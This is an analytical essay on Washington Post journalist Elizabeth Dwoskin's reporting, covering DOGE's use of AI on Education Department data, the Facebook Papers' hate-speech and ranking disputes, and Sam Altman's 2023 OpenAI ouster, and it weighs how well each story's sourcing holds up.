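# Elizabeth Dwoskin's reporting on AI companies and tech power: its recurring themes

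## Who is Elizabeth Dwoskin, and how does her work fit with that of her colleagues?

Elizabeth Dwoskin is a journalist who became The Washington Post's Silicon Valley correspondent in March 2016. She has reported on Facebook, Twitter, OpenAI and the executives and investors around them, often with two colleagues from the paper's technology desk, Nitasha Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck. Recurring subjects in those articles are companies whose internal evidence contradicts their public promises, leaders whom nobody can check, and safety staff who lose influence.

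Dwoskin writes as a reporter, not a commentator, so these themes are inferences from her published articles. She shares the byline on most of those articles with other reporters, which limits what anyone can infer about her alone.

### From consumer data to political power

Dwoskin studied sociocultural anthropology at Columbia University and then earned a master's degree at its journalism school. Her early work had little to do with technology. At the Village Voice, a New York weekly, she investigated slumlords and wrote about a woman who lost a job at Citibank for being "too hot". She then worked at Bloomberg Businessweek, followed by about two and a half years in San Francisco for The Wall Street Journal, where she covered "Big Data", the mass collection and analysis of personal records.

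When the Post hired her, two of its editors, Greg Schneider and David Cho, highlighted some of her Journal stories in a staff announcement, which was published by Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism. One story was about a company that put sensors in neighbourhood shops to show merchants where else their phone-carrying customers went. Another was about how programmers' biases get into software, and a third was about what consumers might face if Google and Microsoft stopped letting advertising companies track people through browser cookies. Hiring announcements are a form of advertising, so the list of stories is more useful than the praise. In all three, a company collects or decides something about people who cannot easily see it happening, which is similar to what she later wrote about Facebook.

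Dwoskin mostly covered social media in her first years at the Post. According to an undated biography from Bioneers, a nonprofit organisation, her subjects included online conspiracies and Russian meddling, and she was on a team that broke more than a dozen stories about Russian operatives. In October 2021 she worked on the Post's coverage of the Facebook Papers, the internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen took from the company.

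Dwoskin covered AI before ChatGPT became famous. WGBH's *Elizabeth Dwoskin*, a speaker's biography from the first phase of the pandemic, already lists her subject as "the rise of data mining, machine learning and AI". The sort of AI story she wrote changed later. In November 2023 she and Tiku published an article about Sam Altman's record as a leader, not what the models built by OpenAI, where he is chief executive, could do.

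By February 2025 she was reporting on technology executives inside the federal government, in a story about Elon Musk's cost-cutting team discussed below. The media database Prowly's *Elizabeth Dwoskin* lists other headlines from this stage about David Sacks, the podcast host who rallied Silicon Valley behind Donald Trump; Chris Buskirk, who helped put technology elites in power in Washington; and a $10 billion Army contract for the software company Palantir. The listing omits dates and co-authors, so it is a rough guide at best. It also includes stories on embryo screening and robots that assist with IVF, which suggests that she never covered politics exclusively.

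The political turn began before Trump returned to office. By March 2023, Dwoskin had already written a long piece on the investor Peter Thiel's political transformation.

### How the desk divided the work

The Washington Post's technology team made up nearly half of its Business staff, according to a memo by business editor Lori Montgomery that Chris Roush (2023) reprinted in *Washington Post makes changes to tech team*. Laura Stevens edited coverage of the big companies, including Musk's, and Mark Seibel handled regulation, privacy and surveillance. Alexis Sobel Fitts handled longer projects and led the AI coverage, coordinating reporters from across the staff.

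Tiku joined the Post in 2019 and wrote about Silicon Valley as a culture. According to Roush (2026), in *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs*, she covered the people who shape that culture and the people affected by its wealth and power. She came from Wired, where she had reported a cover story on turmoil inside Google by interviewing dozens of current and former employees. Such people are insiders, which for all this reporting means current or former employees, board members or associates who tell a reporter what happened inside an organisation. In 2022 she wrote the Post's story about a Google engineer who believed the company's chatbot had come to life.

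De Vynck covered Google and AI. At Bloomberg News he had covered Canadian telecoms, then IBM and start-ups, before he moved to Google and its parent company, according to Talking Biz News' *Bloomberg's De Vynck moves to Google beat; Carville to cover IBM*. Prowly's *Gerrit De Vynck* lists him as the Post's AI and algorithms reporter. The Post had earlier given that job to Greg Bensinger. In the announcement, which appears in Roush (2019), *Washington Post hires WSJ reporter Bensinger*, the Post's editors asked for coverage of how "Google and other powerful tech companies" use algorithms to influence what people buy, where they live and who they work with. De Vynck's stories include a good deal of product and policy news, such as OpenAI adding search to ChatGPT, Meta and Anthropic making their models easier for the US military to use, and the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill.

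Dwoskin's share is harder to define, because Schneider and Cho had asked her to cover "the companies, people, trends and ideas that shape the technology industry", which takes in almost the whole industry. In practice, she tended to approach companies through the people who ran and financed them and those people's connections to one another. Fitts edited the Thiel piece. When the Post later promoted Fitts to run enterprise and investigations, the job included coverage of the "rise and fall of Silicon Valley's most influential powerbrokers", according to Capitol Communicator's *WaPo promotes Alexis Sobel Fitts to technology editor for enterprise and investigations*. Much of Dwoskin's work would fit that description.

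Their beats overlapped, though, and Dwoskin could have covered either of two stories that Cat Zakrzewski, a policy reporter, worked on with colleagues. One was about how Musk overhauled Twitter's safety teams (the staff who study or limit harm from a product), and the other was about Facebook's failures over hate speech in the Global South, as Talking Biz News' *Zakrzewski joining Washington Post White House team* notes.

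Editors also helped shape the themes. Montgomery wanted Stevens's reporters to focus on "stories that reveal how Big Tech influences society and our lives", so Dwoskin's recurring attention to the power of technology companies reflects the desk's priorities as well as her own.

### Seven journalists and one story

On 6 February 2025, for example, the Post published its story about Musk's team, *Elon Musk's DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI to target cuts*. DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency", was the group through which Musk set out to shrink the federal government at the start of Trump's second term. Hannah Natanson, De Vynck, Dwoskin and Danielle Douglas-Gabriel shared the byline, in that order, and a line at the end credited three more journalists with contributions.

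According to the article, which survives in full as Daily Herald's *Elon Musk's DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*, Musk's representatives had put data from across the Education Department into AI software to look for spending to cut. They wanted to examine every dollar the department paid out, from contracts to work trips, and had already marked dozens of contracts. The reporters relied heavily on anonymous sources, people whose identities they knew but did not publish. The support varies a good deal from claim to claim:

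| What the reporters wrote | What they had for it |
|---|---|
| DOGE staff put sensitive data into AI software, including personal details of people who manage grants | Two anonymous sources |
| They reached the software through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service | One of those two |
| They planned to repeat the process at many other agencies | A further anonymous source |
| By the end of January they had access to federal student aid data, with personal information on millions of borrowers | Three anonymous sources, who may overlap with the others |
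| They used training records to put roughly 100 employees on paid leave | One anonymous source; the union president said on the record that most were still on leave |
| A technology unit elsewhere in government would gather contracts in one place for AI analysis | A recording of a staff meeting |

The recording is the strongest evidence, but it concerns a different agency, the General Services Administration, and a plan rather than something already done. The headline claim comes from two people who were anonymous because they feared retaliation. That is a common reason for anonymity, but it leaves readers unable to judge how close the two were to the work.

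Madi Biedermann, a spokesperson for the Education Department, replied that the DOGE representatives were federal employees with the necessary clearances and that there was "nothing inappropriate or nefarious going on". In the remarks the Post quoted, Biedermann neither confirmed nor denied that the team had used AI. DOGE and Microsoft declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately respond. The reporters acknowledged that they did not know which AI tool the team had used, since Azure gives access to tools from many companies. This matters for the article's central privacy concern because putting data into an AI system gives it to whoever operates the system, and the danger depends on who the operator is and the terms on which it holds the data.

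Ten weeks later, 48 members of Congress took up the story in a letter to the White House budget director (Office of Rep. Beyer, *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*, 2025). They described the Education Department data in nearly the same words as the Post, adding "reportedly." They called for an end to the use of unapproved AI systems and asked, among eleven questions, whether AI had made or recommended any decision about a federal employee's job. The letter is good evidence that the article had influence, but it does not independently support the article's accuracy, since the signers cited the Post for the claim and offered no separate knowledge of it.

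The Post later won a Pulitzer Prize for its coverage of the upheaval in federal agencies. The Pulitzer Prizes' page for *The Washington Post* lists a December 2025 article by Natanson and Meryl Kornfield among the winning work. The award went to the newspaper and is not clearly a judgment on the February story or Dwoskin's part in it.

A shared byline means that several reporters are responsible for an article, but readers usually can't learn from it who found the sources, obtained the recording or wrote each paragraph. Nothing in the article supports crediting De Vynck with the passage on Azure and Dwoskin with the passages on Musk's circle, even though those subjects match their beats. To judge how well a claim is confirmed, it makes sense to count the sources rather than the four reporters, because two reporters may have talked to the same official.

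A theme that appears only in Dwoskin's articles with Tiku could as easily be Tiku's. A theme that also appears in her articles with Natanson and De Vynck, and in her Journal stories from before 2016, is more plausibly Dwoskin's, because she is the writer they have in common. Even then, it is hard to rule out the influence of the Post's editors, who chose and shaped stories for everyone on the desk.

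### The layoffs of February 2026

The Post broke up much of this team on 4 February 2026. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff on a video call that the cuts would affect every department, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026). The first count was about 300 journalists laid off, a third of the newsroom. Less than two weeks later, CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) put the loss at nearly half the newsroom.

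Tiku lost her job that day. Roush reported that the layoffs also included Joseph Menn, who covered hacking, surveillance and disinformation (*Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs*, 2026); Heather Kelly, who covered technology in everyday life (*Tech reporter Kelly among Washington Post layoffs*, 2026); and Chris Velazco, who covered personal technology (*Velazco among the Washington Post layoffs*, 2026). Evelyn Larrubia, who led business and technology investigations, left too (Roush, *Larrubia, biz and tech investigations editor, departs Washington Post*, 2026). CJR's *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026) reported that the paper also planned to shrink its San Francisco bureau drastically, although Murray had named technology among the subjects it would now focus on.

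The departure of Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon, also drew particular attention. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has owned the Post since 2013, and Michigan Public (2026) pointed out that Amazon is the main source of his wealth. Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff* (2026) reproduced the message in which O'Donovan announced the end of a job "covering Amazon for Jeff Bezos's Washington Post". Dwoskin also covered subjects close to Bezos's interests. One of her stories followed an engineer who faced online abuse after flying with Blue Origin, his rocket company.

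None of these accounts shows Bezos choosing which reporters to cut. The Post also closed its sports department and books section and dismissed its Middle East correspondents, so the cuts do not look aimed at one beat. The paper had financial reasons to make cuts as well. Traffic from search engines had halved in three years, and more than 250,000 readers had cancelled subscriptions after Bezos stopped the paper's endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024. That decision, and his later instruction that the opinion section defend "personal liberties and free markets", were interventions in the opinion pages, not in news reporting. Even without proof of interference in the news, there was a conflict of interest, because the Post's technology reporters wrote about the power of a small group of very rich people that included the paper's owner.

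It is unclear whether Dwoskin and De Vynck still work at the Post. CJR's reports in the week of the layoffs named neither of them, but those reports named only a few of the roughly 300 people who left. HumanX's *Gerrit De Vynck*, an undated conference profile, lists him as a Post reporter in San Francisco. The site is selling tickets for March 2027, but the profile may be out of date. Meanwhile, the Post has hired Miriam Waldvogel, a 2026 Princeton graduate, to cover technology and AI, Talking Biz News reported.

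## How do her stories test companies' promises against internal evidence?

The February 2025 story on Musk's team relied mostly on anonymous sources. Dwoskin's 2021 Facebook stories had a firmer basis, because she and her colleagues could quote the company's own research. On 25 October that year, she, Tory Newmyer and Shibani Mahtani published a long article on Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran in full as *The case against Mark Zuckerberg*. They compared Zuckerberg's public statements with internal documents that seemed to conflict with them, asked former employees to explain his decisions, and printed Facebook's reply. This method works well when the statement and the document are about the same thing, but in this article they sometimes weren't.

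### How the documents reached reporters

Frances Haugen secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left Facebook in May 2021. Her lawyers used them in at least eight complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors, so like the Post's stories, they contrasted public statements with internal research. They cited Zuckerberg's statements at least 20 times. The Post's comparisons therefore partly follow a case that Haugen's lawyers had already made.

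The Wall Street Journal had the documents first. Haugen's lawyers also gave Congress copies with the names of users and junior employees removed, and 17 American news organisations, including the Post, obtained those copies. The organisations attended joint briefings and agreed to start publishing at 7 a.m. Eastern time on 25 October, partly to give Facebook time to respond, as NBC San Diego explained. Each newsroom then did its own reporting on the shared documents. The Post obtained additional documents and interviewed dozens of current and former Facebook employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021).

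### 94% and less than 5%

Dwoskin and her co-authors wrote that Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook "removes 94 percent of the hate speech it finds", while its researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech. At a Senate hearing in October 2020, Zuckerberg actually said that Facebook was proactively identifying about 94% "of the hate speech we end up taking down", according to *Rosen Transcript Following Questioning of Facebook, Twitter, and Google CEOs*, from Senator Jacky Rosen's office.

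Facebook calls this number the proactive rate. Writing for the company, Kantor (2020) defined it in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* as the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), the latest at the time of the hearing, put the rate at 95%, and Proto Thema (2020) gave the unrounded figure of 94.5%. Zuckerberg's number was accurate, but it excludes hate speech that Facebook never removed.

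If 10,000 posts contain hate speech and Facebook removes 400 of them, it has removed 4% of the hate speech. If its software found 376 of those 400 before anyone complained, and users reported the other 24, its proactive rate is 94%, even though 9,600 posts are still up.

The proactive rate can improve while moderation gets worse. Suppose Facebook makes reporting harder, so that users' reports lead to 12 removals instead of 24. Facebook now removes 388 posts, and its proactive rate rises to 97%. Something like this may have happened. In about 2019, Facebook deliberately made it harder for users to file reports, according to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021). Andy Stone, a company spokesperson, said Facebook had since removed some of the obstacles.

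The Post's paraphrase was loose, but Zuckerberg's own wording encouraged the confusion. In the same sentence of his testimony, he said Facebook used to identify and take down about 20% "of the hate speech on the service". The earliest rate Facebook published, 23.6%, was also a share of removals. A senator could reasonably have concluded that Facebook had gone from catching a fifth of all hate speech to catching nearly all of it.

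The lower figure is less exact than it looks. One of the documents quoted in Haugen's complaints put deletions at "less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted to Facebook", and another said the company acted on about 2%. But Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried part of the Journal's report, described the 2% as a share of views. In mid-2019 an engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech, and in March 2021 a team estimated 3% to 5%. A share of views can be very different from a share of posts, because a few posts get much of the attention, and neither estimate includes posts caught by people rather than software. Facebook staff produced these estimates by running the software on a sample of posts and asking human moderators to check the results.

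Still, all of the estimates are very low, and the first was more than a year old when Zuckerberg testified. The comparison shows that he gave Congress a flattering number and left out the one that measured what Facebook missed, though it doesn't show that his statement about the 94% was false. This is a serious finding even without the loose paraphrase.

Facebook's best reply was that critics should look at prevalence, the share of all content views that include hate speech. Guy Rosen (2021), the company's vice president for integrity, made this argument in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, where he conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Facebook estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of what users see. The estimate fell from 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020 to about 5 in every 10,000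 by the time Rosen wrote.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that Facebook did nothing about 95% of hate speech. When the company isn't confident enough to delete a post, it can show the post to fewer people, which lowers prevalence without raising the removal rate. In the example above, Facebook could leave all 9,600 posts up and still halve how often people saw them. Facebook had also made this argument before the leak, when Zuckerberg told Senator Rosen that companies should be judged on how many people see harmful content. He added that Facebook reported this every quarter, but it didn't publish a prevalence figure for hate speech until the following month.

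Five views in 10,000 is half a million in every billion, and an average hides a lot of variation. According to Ars Technica, Facebook estimated that it was identifying just 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan, where it had no dictionary of slurs in the local languages. Fortune (2020) reported that in November 2020 the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group, asked Facebook for figures on how hate speech affected particular groups, such as Muslims, Black people and Jews.

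### The "race-blind" rules

Facebook already had some data of that kind. Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg described it in *Facebook’s race-blind practices around hate speech* (The Washington Post, November 2021). Haugen's papers provided the article's figures on Black users leaving Facebook, but the Post had obtained the central documents itself.

The documents concerned a two-year project called "worst of the worst". In 2019 researchers asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten posts that users considered most harmful, five were about Black people and two about LGBTQ people. But Facebook's software was mostly removing other kinds of hate speech. According to an April 2020 document, about 90% of hate speech takedowns were for expressions of contempt, inferiority and disgust aimed at White people and men, though the reporters noted that the period covered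 by this figure was unclear. The company's rules treated all races and sexes alike, and the software was better at finding common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" than rarer and more harmful ones.

The reporters contrasted this with a public claim from 2019 that Facebook's algorithms proactively caught more than 80% of hate speech. That figure appears to be the proactive rate again, which Facebook (2021) gave as 80.5% of the hate speech it took down in late 2019, so the Post left out the denominator a second time. The argument still holds, because software can find most of what Facebook removes and still be finding the wrong things.

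The article later gives a stronger example of a contradiction. Laura Murphy, who led an independent civil rights audit of Facebook, said the company had told her it did not collect data on which groups hate speech targeted. The project's documents contained such data. Stone replied that Facebook had approached the audit with "transparency and openness", which does not explain the discrepancy.

In response to their findings, the researchers proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: people who are Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of more than one race. Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy, and other leaders rejected the most substantive changes in February 2020. Stone said that under the plan, the software would have automatically removed fewer hateful posts, such as claims that women are inferior. That is a real objection, and the article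 acknowledges that the plan did not cover comments against women and Mexicans, although Facebook would still have deleted direct threats against anyone.

The article also suggests a political motive. A document prepared for Kaplan warned that "conservative partners" might object. This proves that someone raised the concern, but it doesn't prove that the concern determined the decision, and three of the Post's sources said the leaders worried about protecting too few groups.

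Dwoskin had already discussed the project in WBUR's *Facebook To Start Moderating Anti-Black Comments More Than Anti-White Ones* (2020), after The Washington Post's *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms* presented it as a major reversal of policy. A year later, she and her colleagues reported how much of it the leaders had turned down. The main change the leaders had approved was an end to automatic removal of content aimed at White people, men and Americans.

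### Do social networks polarise people?

In March 2021 Zuckerberg told a House hearing that it was "not at all clear from the evidence or research" that social networks polarise people, according to the hearing transcript. He argued that polarisation in America was rising long before social networks existed and was stable or falling in many other countries where they were popular. Dwoskin and her co-authors replied in half a sentence that Facebook's own researchers "had repeatedly found that they do", but named no study.

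Other reports on the Facebook Papers fill some of that gap. In 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account for "Carol Smith", an imaginary conservative woman in North Carolina who followed Fox News and Melania Trump. Within a day, Facebook's page recommendations to her had reached what the researcher called a "quite troubling, polarizing state". By the second day they included a group linked to the QAnon conspiracy movement, NBC San Diego reported. That same year, a political party in Poland told Facebook researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of a change in Facebook's algorithm, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

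These findings are about what Facebook recommended and rewarded. Carol had no opinions to change, and the Polish party was estimating its own behaviour. Neither case compares people who use Facebook with people who don't. The findings make it plausible that Facebook polarises its users, but the Post's "found that they do" is stronger than this evidence supports. Zuckerberg was also talking about research in general, which could be mixed even if every internal study pointed the same way. His argument is weak too, because Facebook could have accelerated a trend that it didn't start.

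A moment later, Zuckerberg told the hearing it was "not accurate" that algorithms show people content that makes them angry because this is good for business. The internal research conflicts more directly with this denial. Facebook employees had been writing memos about a version of the problem since 2018.

### The limit on reshares

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led friends and family to interact, and said he expected this to reduce the time people spent on the site. The company began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz reported that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers for how closely people were connected. Before multipliers, four significant comments (120 points) outscored a hundred likes (100 points), regardless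 of the comments' tone.

Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. He had presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being, but internal memos gave another reason: comments, likes and reshares had all declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The change slowed the decline in comments, but it also rewarded arguments. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of a post on things "almost all white people" say, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people fighting about race. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the weight on reshares was making angry voices louder.

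One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", boosted a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would also share it or comment on it. Researchers wanted to limit that boost. The Post reported that doing so reduced coronavirus misinformation by up to 38% in early tests. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team, presented the idea to Zuckerberg and then wrote to colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She added that Facebook would not launch the change if there was a "material tradeoff" with MSI.

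This is the best-supported comparison in the article. Stepanov wrote down the chief executive's condition at the time, including the measure the chief executive was protecting. A former employee who worked on the proposals told the Post that the team had revised them for months and was deflated by his response. In its replies printed in the article, Facebook does not deny that he set the condition.

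However, Zuckerberg probably turned down a narrower change than the Post made it sound. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokesperson, told the Post that the company "later" made the change in full for political and health content. Hagey and Horwitz dated this to the spring of 2020 and reported that Stepanov was asking to *extend* a change Facebook had already made for those subjects. If they are right, the change already covered posts that Facebook's software recognised as health-related, which should include much of the coronavirus misinformation behind the 38% figure. The Post mentioned the spread of that misinformation just before describing the refusal, so a reader would easily assume that Zuckerberg had let it continue.

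An undated internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, supports the Journal's version. In it, staff refer to an existing launch for civic and health content only and plan a month-long test of a wider one in countries at risk of violence. They say the wider version mattered because, in many of those countries, the software meant to recognise civic posts missed a lot of them. Limiting the change to certain subjects therefore left out many posts it was meant to cover, but the 38% figure doesn't measure that effect.

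TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* reports that Zuckerberg approved several of the proposals at the April meeting, including one to demote posts based on each user's feedback. Another proposal was to let software act on posts that *probably* broke the rules, which might have cut harmful material by up to 17%. The Post reported that Zuckerberg supported it only for emergencies, but Facebook's Lever said it was never an emergency measure and that the company had adopted it for graphic violence, nudity and hostile speech.

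### What the documents leave out

Facebook's general defence, as Lever told the Post, was that reporters had relied on "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context". *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) quotes a company statement accusing critics of picking quotations to make complex questions seem to have one right answer. Facebook also said it had invested $13 billion and had more than 40,000 people working on safety.

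The spending figures are evidence of effort, but they don't show whether the effort worked or why Zuckerberg refused a particular proposal. The complaint about context is stronger, because Haugen chose what to copy and reporters chose what to quote. Context does affect two of the comparisons above, because prevalence matters for the 5% figure and the earlier launch matters for the reshare limit. But Stepanov's memo is still evidence, and context does not explain what Facebook told Murphy.

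Robby Soave (2021), in *The Facebook Papers Are a Big Fat Nothingburger*, argued that the documents did not justify the media's fear of Zuckerberg, and cited the Post's headline, "Insiders say Facebook's CEO chose growth over safety". The headline is fair about the reshare limit, but it goes further than the documents do if it describes everything Zuckerberg decided, given what he approved at the same meeting.

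An internal document can prove that employees measured a problem, and sometimes that an executive heard about it, but it is much weaker evidence of what the executive was thinking. The Post acknowledged that the papers rarely recorded Zuckerberg's own views, and even Stepanov's memo is her summary of what he said. Former employees told the Post that this lack of direct records was unsurprising because he passed on decisions through a small inner circle. That may be true, but the argument for his personal responsibility relies most on interviews where the written record is thinnest. For example, the article's account of his decision to accept more censorship in Vietnam comes from three anonymous sources.

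Some of the interviewees were also critics of Facebook. Brian Boland, a former vice president, left in 2020 after coming to believe that the company was polarising society. He later told CBS News that the April 2020 memo was a "perfect, straightforward example" of growth conflicting with safety. His experience makes his views on how Facebook made decisions worth hearing, but this is his interpretation of a document that others can also read.

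The Facebook Papers are now easier to consult. Gizmodo's *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, published many of the documents. Since October 2023, Harvard has also offered a searchable archive of more than 800 of them to anyone who registers, according to GIJN.

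## What do her stories say about leaders' power, and have the anonymous accounts held up?

Mark Zuckerberg controls 58% of Facebook's voting shares. Shareholders elect the directors, so he could replace any board that tried to dismiss him. Marc Goldstein of Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, told Dwoskin and her co-authors that this was "unprecedented at a company of this scale".

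Their October 2021 article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, begins in Vietnam, where the ruling Communist Party told Facebook in late 2020 to censor dissidents or risk going offline. Facebook earned more than $1 billion a year there, by Amnesty International's estimate. Three anonymous sources said Zuckerberg personally decided to comply.

Facebook defended the choice, saying it wanted its services to "remain available for millions of people who rely on them every day". Readers therefore depend on the anonymous sources mainly for who made the decision and why. Their claim that Zuckerberg made it is easy to believe, because he had already said publicly that he made the final call in the company's most sensitive content decisions. One source recalled him arguing that leaving Vietnam would harm free speech more than the censorship would, which is a reasonable argument for one concession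 but would also justify further ones.

The reporters' figures are less conclusive. Facebook blocked more than 2,200 posts by Vietnamese users in the second half of 2020, up from 834 in the previous six months. But the decision came late in the year, so some of the increase may have happened before it.

Sam Altman had no such protection at OpenAI, where a nonprofit board governed the company and could fire him. The board fired him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned as chief executive within five days.

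### The article on Altman

On 22 November, the day Altman announced his return, the Post published Dwoskin and Tiku's article about his career. The full text is available from Gulf News as *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. Its main finding was about Y Combinator, the start-up investor and training programme that Altman led from 2014 to 2019. Three anonymous sources said that its co-founder Paul Graham, who had chosen Altman for the job, flew from the United Kingdom to San Francisco in 2019 to remove him.

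Two of those people and a fourth person said that Altman had a reputation for putting personal priorities ahead of his official duties. They also said his absences annoyed his colleagues and some of the start-ups he was supposed to help. One person said OpenAI was the largest of his other priorities. Graham did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

Dwoskin and Tiku also reported that Altman had used a fund he created with his brother Jack to invest in start-ups he found through Y Combinator. They described this as a concern unrelated to his removal and noted that other founders did the same until Y Combinator limited the practice.

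The reporters based their account of OpenAI on one person familiar with the board's proceedings, who said the directors had voted to dismiss Altman because he was trying to avoid any checks on his power. This contradicted the widespread view that he and the board had fallen out over safety. The same source said that Altman, while negotiating his return, would not talk to any prospective director he didn't already know. The reporters also printed a conflicting account from someone familiar with Altman's thinking, who said Altman was willing to meet everyone on the board's shortlist except one person, whom he rejected on ethical grounds.

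Altman's defenders spoke on the record. Ron Conway, an investor who had been friendly with him since the mid-2000s, said that OpenAI's employees felt a "rogue board of directors" had mistreated him, and that he had "never seen this kind of loyalty anywhere". Nearly all of the company's 770 staff had threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. Keith Rabois of the investment firm Founders Fund praised Altman's eye for talent and attributed his polarising reputation to envy. The reporters disclosed that Altman had officiated at Rabois's wedding.

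This is good evidence that Altman inspired people, but it doesn't disprove the charge that he avoided oversight. His staff's loyalty may even explain how he survived, because a board can't easily dismiss someone if nearly all the staff will leave with him. In a 2024 podcast clip that Musk's lawyers later played in court, Altman said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work", according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). He called this a failure of governance.

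Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. His dismissal threatened a deal that would have let long-serving staff sell their shares, as Tiku reported in a December story that Gizmodo summarised in *New Report Accuses Sam Altman of Being a Terrible Boss*.

### Was the dispute about safety?

Four days before the Altman article, Tiku had co-written a different explanation. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) cited people familiar with the matter and described a struggle between Altman's push to sell OpenAI's technology and the safety concerns of Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a board member. One anonymous source said that some employees thought Altman's focus on consumer products and revenue conflicted with OpenAI's mission to develop AI that benefits all of humanity. The reporters also noted that two of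 the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, worked for think tanks backed by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on preventing AI catastrophes.

That first article already contained a reason to doubt the safety explanation. The reporters had obtained a memo in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". On 22 November, Dwoskin and Tiku attributed the safety explanation to "numerous news media reports", which included the Post's own.

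Tiku's December story supports the later version. Two anonymous sources told her that the board had received complaints that Altman was "psychologically abusive" and set employees against one another. They called the complaints a major factor in his dismissal. According to Gizmodo, they also said the directors acted partly because they thought his behaviour would make him impossible to oversee. This agrees with what the November source said about avoided checks, although that source could be one of these two.

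An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the board's decision to fire Altman, according to Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the crisis. Taylor was responding to an interview with Toner, which Zeff (2024) covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*. Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that they had come to feel they couldn't believe what he told them.

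Taylor and Toner could both be right. A director may have no objection to a particular product and still want to fire a chief executive whose account of its safety checks she can't trust. Dwoskin and Tiku separated safety from power too sharply, since the board needed honest information to judge whether OpenAI was being safe. Still, their source described the directors' immediate complaint better than the Post's first article had.

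### Did Y Combinator fire him?

Toner also said in the May 2024 interview that Y Combinator had fired Altman, which Zeff noted the Post had reported. Graham denied it that month. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He* (2026) reproduced Graham's statement, in which he said that Altman had run both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. According to Graham, when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and another Y Combinator founder, told Altman that they should find someone else to run Y Combinator if he was going to work on OpenAI full-time. Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham said, adding that they would have been equally happy if Altman had given up OpenAI.

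Much of this fits the Post's account. Colleagues would ask a president to choose if he was often absent and mainly interested in another organisation. Graham's statement also does not mention the flight to San Francisco. The two accounts conflict over whether Altman could have stayed. If he could have, Dwoskin and Tiku were wrong to write that Graham came to give him "the boot".

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz profiled Altman in The New Yorker. They reported that by 2018 several Y Combinator partners were frustrated enough to complain to Graham. He and Livingston then apparently spoke frankly with Altman, and Graham told people afterwards that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting. Farrow and Marantz also wrote that Graham once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Their evidence came from several Y Combinator founders and partners and from material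 from the period.

Some of the supporting evidence is public. In May 2019 a Y Combinator blog post said Altman was becoming chairman. Someone later changed it to say he had left any formal position, and then that phrase disappeared too. A 2021 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman, which Altman says he didn't learn until much later. This suggests a messier exit than Graham described, but it is little evidence of why Altman left.

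The New Yorker's account supports the Post's claim that others pushed Altman out of Y Combinator, but the two give different reasons. Dwoskin and Tiku's sources complained of his self-interest and absence. The Post article also quoted an accusation of lying, but it came from Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, and concerned his time at OpenAI. The magazine's sources may include some of the same people, so the two articles may not be fully independent.

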